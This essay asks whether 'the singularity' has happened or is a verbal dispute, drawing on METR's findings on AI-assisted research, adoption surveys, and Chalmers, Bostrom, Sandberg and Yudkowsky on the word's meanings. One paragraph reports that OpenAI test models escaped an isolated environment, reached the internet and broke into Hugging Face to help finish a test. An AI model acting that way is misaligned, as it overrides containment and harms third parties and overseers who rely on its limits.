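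Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found the report alarming. He wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion.

A doubled pace is a large change, but it doesn't yet show that an explosion has begun, which would require the speed-up itself to keep growing as the models improve. If AI makes researchers twice as fast and the effect stays at that level, progress follows a steeper exponential curve than before. One year of data, with such a wide range of uncertainty, isn't enough to tell which is happening.

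Anthropic's staff told METR that AI contributes to research mainly by assisting, not by working fully autonomously, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In the LessWrong commenter's terms, this is still "zoom", not "foom". It therefore partly meets ABC's definition of a singularity, AI that can improve itself, but not Chalmers's, though that looks much closer than it did a year ago.

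Bauschard's best example of the loop is weaker than it seems. In October OpenAI published a proof about multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers that AI depends on. The number of steps rises as a power of the tables' size n, and the proof lowers the best known power from about 2.37 to 2.25. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, this would cut the work to a third if nothing else changed. But these powers describe what happens as n grows without limit. Earlier record-breaking methods needed so many extra steps at practical sizes that nobody used them, and the lower power alone doesn't show that the new method avoids this problem.

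### How far AI has spread

On the effects view, the test is whether the world at large has been transformed, and most companies still don't use AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, that the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau they used AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that rate, reaching 90 percent would take about eleven more years, though it may well take less if adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve.

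Many companies that use AI can't identify any profit from it. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. The survey relies on companies' own answers, and managers may not know how much AI has contributed.

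Software should be one of the first industries to change, since AI is so good at writing it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match. Some of the extra coding may have improved the programs in ways that don't show up in the number of releases. Still, the findings roughly fit Max More's prediction that a superintelligence would have to work at the pace of slower organisations.

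AI already affects people who have never used it. ABC News reports that companies have attributed thousands of job cuts to AI, and that the economy increasingly depends on spending to build it. But much of that spending is based on what investors expect AI to do later, and it would stop if they lost confidence.

One event of 2026 doesn't fit the usual account of diffusion, in which people decide whether to adopt a technology. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into another company, Hugging Face, in search of material that would help them complete the test. The models affected Hugging Face even though nobody there had adopted them. If AI systems often acted this way, slow adoption would limit their effects much less. But a single break-in falls far short of transforming the world, and on the effects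 view the singularity has not happened.

### Infinity and the laws of physics

No AI result so far bears on changing the laws of physics, and AI's growth has shown no sign of becoming infinite. METR's time horizon would stay finite even if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, which Naam doubts it will. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold each year, from one working week now to about two working years by late 2028.

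METR's original chart showed a doubling about every four months, and it might be tempting to conclude that the doublings are getting shorter. If each one took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting at four months, they would all fit into

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

and the horizon would then be infinite. But METR used different tasks for the two figures, so they aren't two terms of the same series. Von Foerster and his students at least had 24 data points for their doomsday.

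The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't bring AI any closer to solving the halting problem, the one task that would need unlimited time travel. As with Goldbach's conjecture, mathematicians can write a program that searches for a violation of the hypothesis and stops if it finds one. Alpöge and Claude's proof means that this program will run forever, but it settles only one case of the halting problem.

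Some of the newest claims would add to the list of things that no machine can do quickly. Bauschard reports that Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture about which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently. If either proof is right, some families of formulas have no efficient method of the kind the conjecture describes, and no AI could find one, however intelligent it was.

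The work most relevant to the physics view is a proposed quantum theory of gravity, which a Stanford physicist named Chandrasekaran developed over months of work with Astra. Bauschard says it covers gravity without matter. It would have to include matter and agree with experiments before it could help settle whether time machines are possible. Even then, it would describe the laws of physics without changing them.

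## Whether the dispute is only about a word

Two people could accept all the evidence from 2026 and still disagree about whether Elon Musk was right to welcome everyone to the singularity. Nick Bostrom anticipated this problem in his comment for the 1998 discussion. He noted that Vernor Vinge seemed to believe three separate claims: that technological development would become extremely fast (which Bostrom called Verticality), that somebody would create superhuman AI (Superintelligence), and that nobody could know in advance what the world would be like afterwards (Unpredictability).

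Bostrom asked what people should say if Verticality and Superintelligence were true but Unpredictability was false. They could say that no singularity had occurred, or that one had and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this "a purely verbal question", but he wanted people to be clear about it so that they wouldn't talk past one another.

Three claims that can each be true or false allow eight possible futures. Someone who knows which one has happened learns nothing more about the world by deciding whether to call it a singularity.

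### Nine meanings and three schools

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and complained that even Vinge used several in his 1993 essay. The first column of the table paraphrases his list, and the other columns apply each meaning to the laboratory's superhuman machine and to a machine that can visit any past date.

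| Meaning of "singularity" | Is superhuman AI enough? | Is unlimited time travel enough? | Must the effects have spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy with it | No | No | Yes |
| Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | If people use it for research | If travellers bring back later designs | No |
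| Intelligence explosion: smarter systems keep making themselves smarter | Only if it improves itself | No | No |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Yes | No | No |
| Prediction horizon: people can't predict what comes next | Partly | Partly | For predictions about daily life |
| Phase transition: a new form of organisation takes over, such as machines succeeding humans | No | No | Yes |
| Complexity disaster: a more and more interconnected world becomes unstable and reaches a crisis | No | No | Yes |
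| Inflexion point: growth stops speeding up and begins to slow | No | No | Yes |
| Infinite progress: the rate of progress becomes infinite within a finite time | No, under known physics | Arguably | No |

Superhuman AI alone would count as a singularity under only one of the nine meanings, the emergence of superintelligence. Most of the others depend on what the AI does afterwards.

With time travel, any finite amount of progress could arrive on a single day, which comes close to infinite progress. A research team could fly to a distant star, work there for a thousand years and return on the day it left. Another could work for a million years and return on that same day. Each team would still have worked at an ordinary rate by its own clocks. Sandberg thought that few people, if any, considered infinite progress plausible. He named Frank Tipler's collapsing universe as a possible exception,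 although the minds inside it would never experience its end.

The list does not include a break in the laws of physics. If common usage determined the word's meaning, the physics view would have very little support.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already sorted the meanings into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim:

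- **Accelerating Change.** The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions fairly precisely.
- **Event Horizon.** The core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable.
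- **Intelligence Explosion.** The core claim is that smarter minds can find ways to become smarter still. The strong claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, until physical limits stop the process.

Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, but that the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law to describe the computers of 2099, well after superhuman AI arrives, assumes that such minds are predictable and won't speed up chip design.

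The word can therefore hide disagreements as well as create them. Someone who expects progress to follow a smooth curve and someone who expects the future to be completely unpredictable may both say that the singularity is coming, and so think they agree.

### Banning the word

David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) offers a test for such cases. It begins with a puzzle from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, always keeping the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He passes to its north, east, south and west, but he is never behind it. Everyone in the argument knows where the man and the squirrel are at each moment, and the argument ends once people say which of the two they mean by "going round".

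Chalmers tests whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and its obvious synonyms, then seeing whether the parties can still find a disagreement that was part of the original dispute. Roughly, a disagreement counts as part of the original dispute if settling it either way would bring the parties to agree about the original sentence too. If they find no such disagreement, the dispute was wholly verbal. The method can fail for words so basic that no others can express the same idea, which may be true of "good". "Singularity" is not that basic, since everyone who uses it can explain it in other words.

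Suppose Ann holds the capability view, Bob the physics view and Carol the effects view. They all know that the laboratory finished its machine on Monday, that it obeys ordinary physics, and that by Tuesday it has affected nobody outside. Ann thinks the singularity has happened, Bob thinks it hasn't, and Carol thinks it hasn't happened yet.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol stop using the word "singularity". Ann says that the laboratory has made a mind more capable than any human's. Bob says that nothing has become infinite and no law of physics has broken. Carol says that life outside the laboratory is the same as last week. All three accept these claims and have nothing left to argue about, so their dispute about Tuesday was only about the word.

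They might still have real disagreements about the future. Perhaps Ann expects the machine to transform the economy within two years, and Carol thinks it will take sixty. But if Carol came to agree with Ann's estimate, she would still say on Tuesday that the singularity hadn't happened yet, and Ann would still say that it had. So their dispute isn't about the speed of the transformation. Speed would be the main issue if Carol and a friend who shared her definition were arguing about whether the singularity would come by 2040. Chalmers makes the general point that whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal or factual depends on who is disagreeing and what they already agree about.

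Bob could object that, even with all the facts settled, he and Ann still disagree about which event *really is* a singularity. Chalmers considers this reaction and finds it hard to see what could depend on the answer. A survey can answer the question if it is about how English speakers use the word. If it is supposed to be about something more, he thinks caring about it for its own sake would be "fetishistic".

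In the 1998 debate, Vinge and Robin Hanson accidentally ran something like this test. After Vinge softened the word "unknowable", Hanson still disagreed with him, but mainly about timing. Their dispute was partly verbal, and Chalmers thinks such disputes are common in philosophy.

Other philosophers urge caution about calling a philosophical debate merely verbal. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* calls this a severe charge with a heavy burden of proof, because it accuses people who have argued carefully of arguing about nothing. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that if the charge is correct, the right response is to declare the dispute over. A mistaken charge could therefore end an argument that still had something to settle.

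Ann, Bob and Carol differ only in what they call a singularity, so it is easy to show that their dispute is about a word. This is harder to show for somebody like Max More. When he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", he was choosing a word, but he was also predicting that the world would change continuously, and he could be wrong about that.

### What is left to find out

In a 1998 message to the mailing list, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky reduced the question of whether a singularity would happen to six factual matters that he thought people could usefully argue about: the progress of computers, the way a self-improving AI would develop, the technology superhuman minds would produce, the technology for enhancing human brains, the cognitive science of enhanced minds, and the course of human society. He thought the alternative was "battling analogies", which nobody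 could resolve. The comparison between humans and goldfish is an example.

At least five questions survive a ban on the word:

- How long would it take, once somebody had built a superhuman machine, for most people's lives to change greatly?
- Would each improvement to the machine lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size?
- Which forecasts would fail, and would they fail because people weren't clever enough or because nothing in the laws of physics settled the outcome?
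- Do the laws of physics allow journeys into the past, and could a superhuman AI work out how to make one?
- How close is existing AI to the best humans at choosing research questions and judging arguments?

The answers could matter enormously. Suppose each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further ones. A single improvement then produces a total of

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

improvements before the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements and the numbers are still rising. Ann, Bob and Carol could measure this figure without agreeing on the meaning of a single disputed word.

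Other questions are only about the word "singularity". Once everyone agrees on what happened and when, no factual disagreement remains about whether the singularity took place on Monday or sixty years later, or whether the superhuman machine or the time machine better deserves the name.

Damien Sullivan suggests that companies brought about the singularity long ago. Testing whether the dispute over this is only verbal means restating it without the word "singularity", and then without "superhuman mind", because people disagree about that term too. Chalmers recommends banning each further disputed term in this way. Without either term, people can agree that Boeing builds aircraft no single employee fully understands, and that the ideas come from its employees.

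Dividing a subject up like this can hide connections between its parts, as the blog post *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) warns about its own division of the topic into three theses. Speed and predictability, for example, are connected. If people need twenty years to understand a superhuman invention, they can keep up with a machine that produces one every thirty years, but not with a machine that produces one every month.

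### Yudkowsky's case for a real event

Hanson complained during the 1998 exchange that people were spending more time trying to understand Yudkowsky's concept of the singularity than Vinge's. Yudkowsky replied in the same thread, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, "I'm asking about *Earth's* Singularity." He saw the singularity as an event that happens to a civilisation, which Vinge had noticed rather than invented. He thought people's ideas about the event, including his own, mattered only if they described it accurately. If the singularity came about through enhanced human brains, his detailed account of self-improving AI would be irrelevant, however reasonable it had seemed.

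The history of the word "malaria" seriously challenges the claim that definitions are just a matter of choice. The name comes from the Italian for "bad air", which doctors once blamed for the disease. When scientists traced it to a parasite carried by mosquitoes, people concluded that doctors had been wrong about malaria, not that it didn't exist. They had been using the word for whatever was making the patients ill, so they could correct the definition when they learned the cause. Similarly, nobody would have to give up the word "singularity", despite its mathematical origin, if the event turned out to involve no infinity.

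But doctors had patients to point to, and no singularity has happened on Earth yet. Until one does, only a description can determine which event the word refers to. In the same message, Yudkowsky described a singularity that would bring minds smarter than humans, a future that nobody could know in advance and new basic rules, and that would feed on itself. He didn't say which of these features an event could lack and still be a singularity, so Bostrom's question about the word arises again.

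The best defense of Yudkowsky's view is that the features might have a common cause. If superhuman intelligence produces rapid progress, positive feedback and a loss of foresight together, then it is useful to have one word for all of them and sensible to define it by their cause. If they occur separately, the word may have to be divided, as "jade" was in the nineteenth century after a chemist discovered that it covered two different minerals.

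Whether the features belong together is a factual question, and the answer favors the capability view over the physics view. Unlimited time travel would also upset people's forecasts, but for a different reason, and it needn't make anybody smarter. Using one word for both would group them by a shared symptom, as doctors once grouped very different diseases as "fevers".

Chalmers's paper suggests a way to keep this insight without fighting over the word. He discusses philosophers who say they care about what knowledge or meaning really is, not about the concept. He thinks they would do better to say which explanatory role interests them and what can play it. Yudkowsky could then ask which future event, if any, will end the period in which human brains produce all technological progress. That question is about Earth and has an answer, and he can ask it without using the word "singularity".

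### Practical reasons to argue about usage

Some verbal disputes matter in practice. Chalmers's examples include laws, contracts, and loaded words such as "torture", where whether a community applies the word to an act can change how people treat that act. If two companies signed a contract that ended "at the singularity", a court would have to decide what they meant, and a lot of money could depend on the ruling.

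People also argue about words to influence what others take seriously. For example, two sports journalists might agree on how fast a racehorse runs but disagree about whether it is an athlete. They may really be arguing about whether it should be eligible for an athlete of the year award. Philosophers call this a metalinguistic negotiation.

Ann and Bob may be doing the same. Bob may reserve the word for a breakdown in the laws of physics because he thinks people are too easily impressed by computers. Ann may use it for superhuman AI because she wants governments to prepare for it. In that case, their disagreement is real, but they would probably make more progress by discussing what governments should do.

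### Whether to replace the word

Several of the 1998 commenters wanted a different name. Peter McCluskey proposed "the transcendence" or "the transcension" because he thought the mathematical associations of "singularity" led people to expect a vertical jump. Damien Broderick called the event "the Spike", after the shape of the curve on a graph. Alexander Chislenko preferred "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on the observer, can be approached from many directions and keeps moving away.

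Sandberg found that the mathematical associations also led some people to make the opposite mistake. They assumed that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and dismissed the subject as unphysical. This is probably worse than McCluskey's problem, because it lets people reject a prediction about superhuman AI by refuting a claim about infinity that hardly anybody makes.

Brian Atkins argued in a comment under the blog post *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004) that the mathematical name would fit better if the change were very fast. If AI rapidly improved itself, he wrote, people might look back and identify "75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed", and the word would come very close to its mathematical roots. Those 75.8 hours would take up less than a tenth of a millimetre on a metre-wide chart of a century, so the line would look vertical, though it would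 look like an ordinary steep curve on a chart of that week. How well the name fits therefore depends partly on a fact about speed, but even the fastest change he described would have a finite speed.

The proposed substitutes for "singularity" have problems too, because each takes a side on a question that the evidence hasn't settled. "Transcension" suggests that people will rise to something higher, but the event might kill them. "Horizon" implies that the main change is in what people can see. "Spike" describes a sharp rise on a graph, which is usually followed by a fall.

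Bostrom (2014) avoided the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura". He used "intelligence explosion" and "machine superintelligence" instead.

Bostrom could present even his most dramatic figures without the word "singularity". He cited an estimate by Hanson that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years in the age of hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks, and the economy would then grow roughly 67 million-fold in a year. Bostrom allowed that people persuaded by these figures might find such growth hard to imagine without minds much faster and more efficient than ours, but he thought the case for taking machine superintelligence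 seriously didn't need to rest on extrapolations.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions by what AI has to improve to keep progress accelerating. In a software explosion, better programs are enough. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs better chip production as well. A software explosion would probably be faster than a full-stack one, because training a new model takes much less time than building a factory.

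These narrower terms separate ideas that "singularity" combines. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *What are the differences between a singularity...* explains that a hard takeoff doesn't require AI to improve itself, since improvements made by humans might produce a big enough leap. Self-improvement could also begin gradually, and Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely even though he predicts a slow takeoff.

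The institute that published Yudkowsky's three schools has also dropped the word "singularity" from its name. Goertzel (2015) describes it as "formerly Singularity Institute for AI". Under the old name, its website defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". This is the capability view, and the definition is just as clear without the word "singularity".
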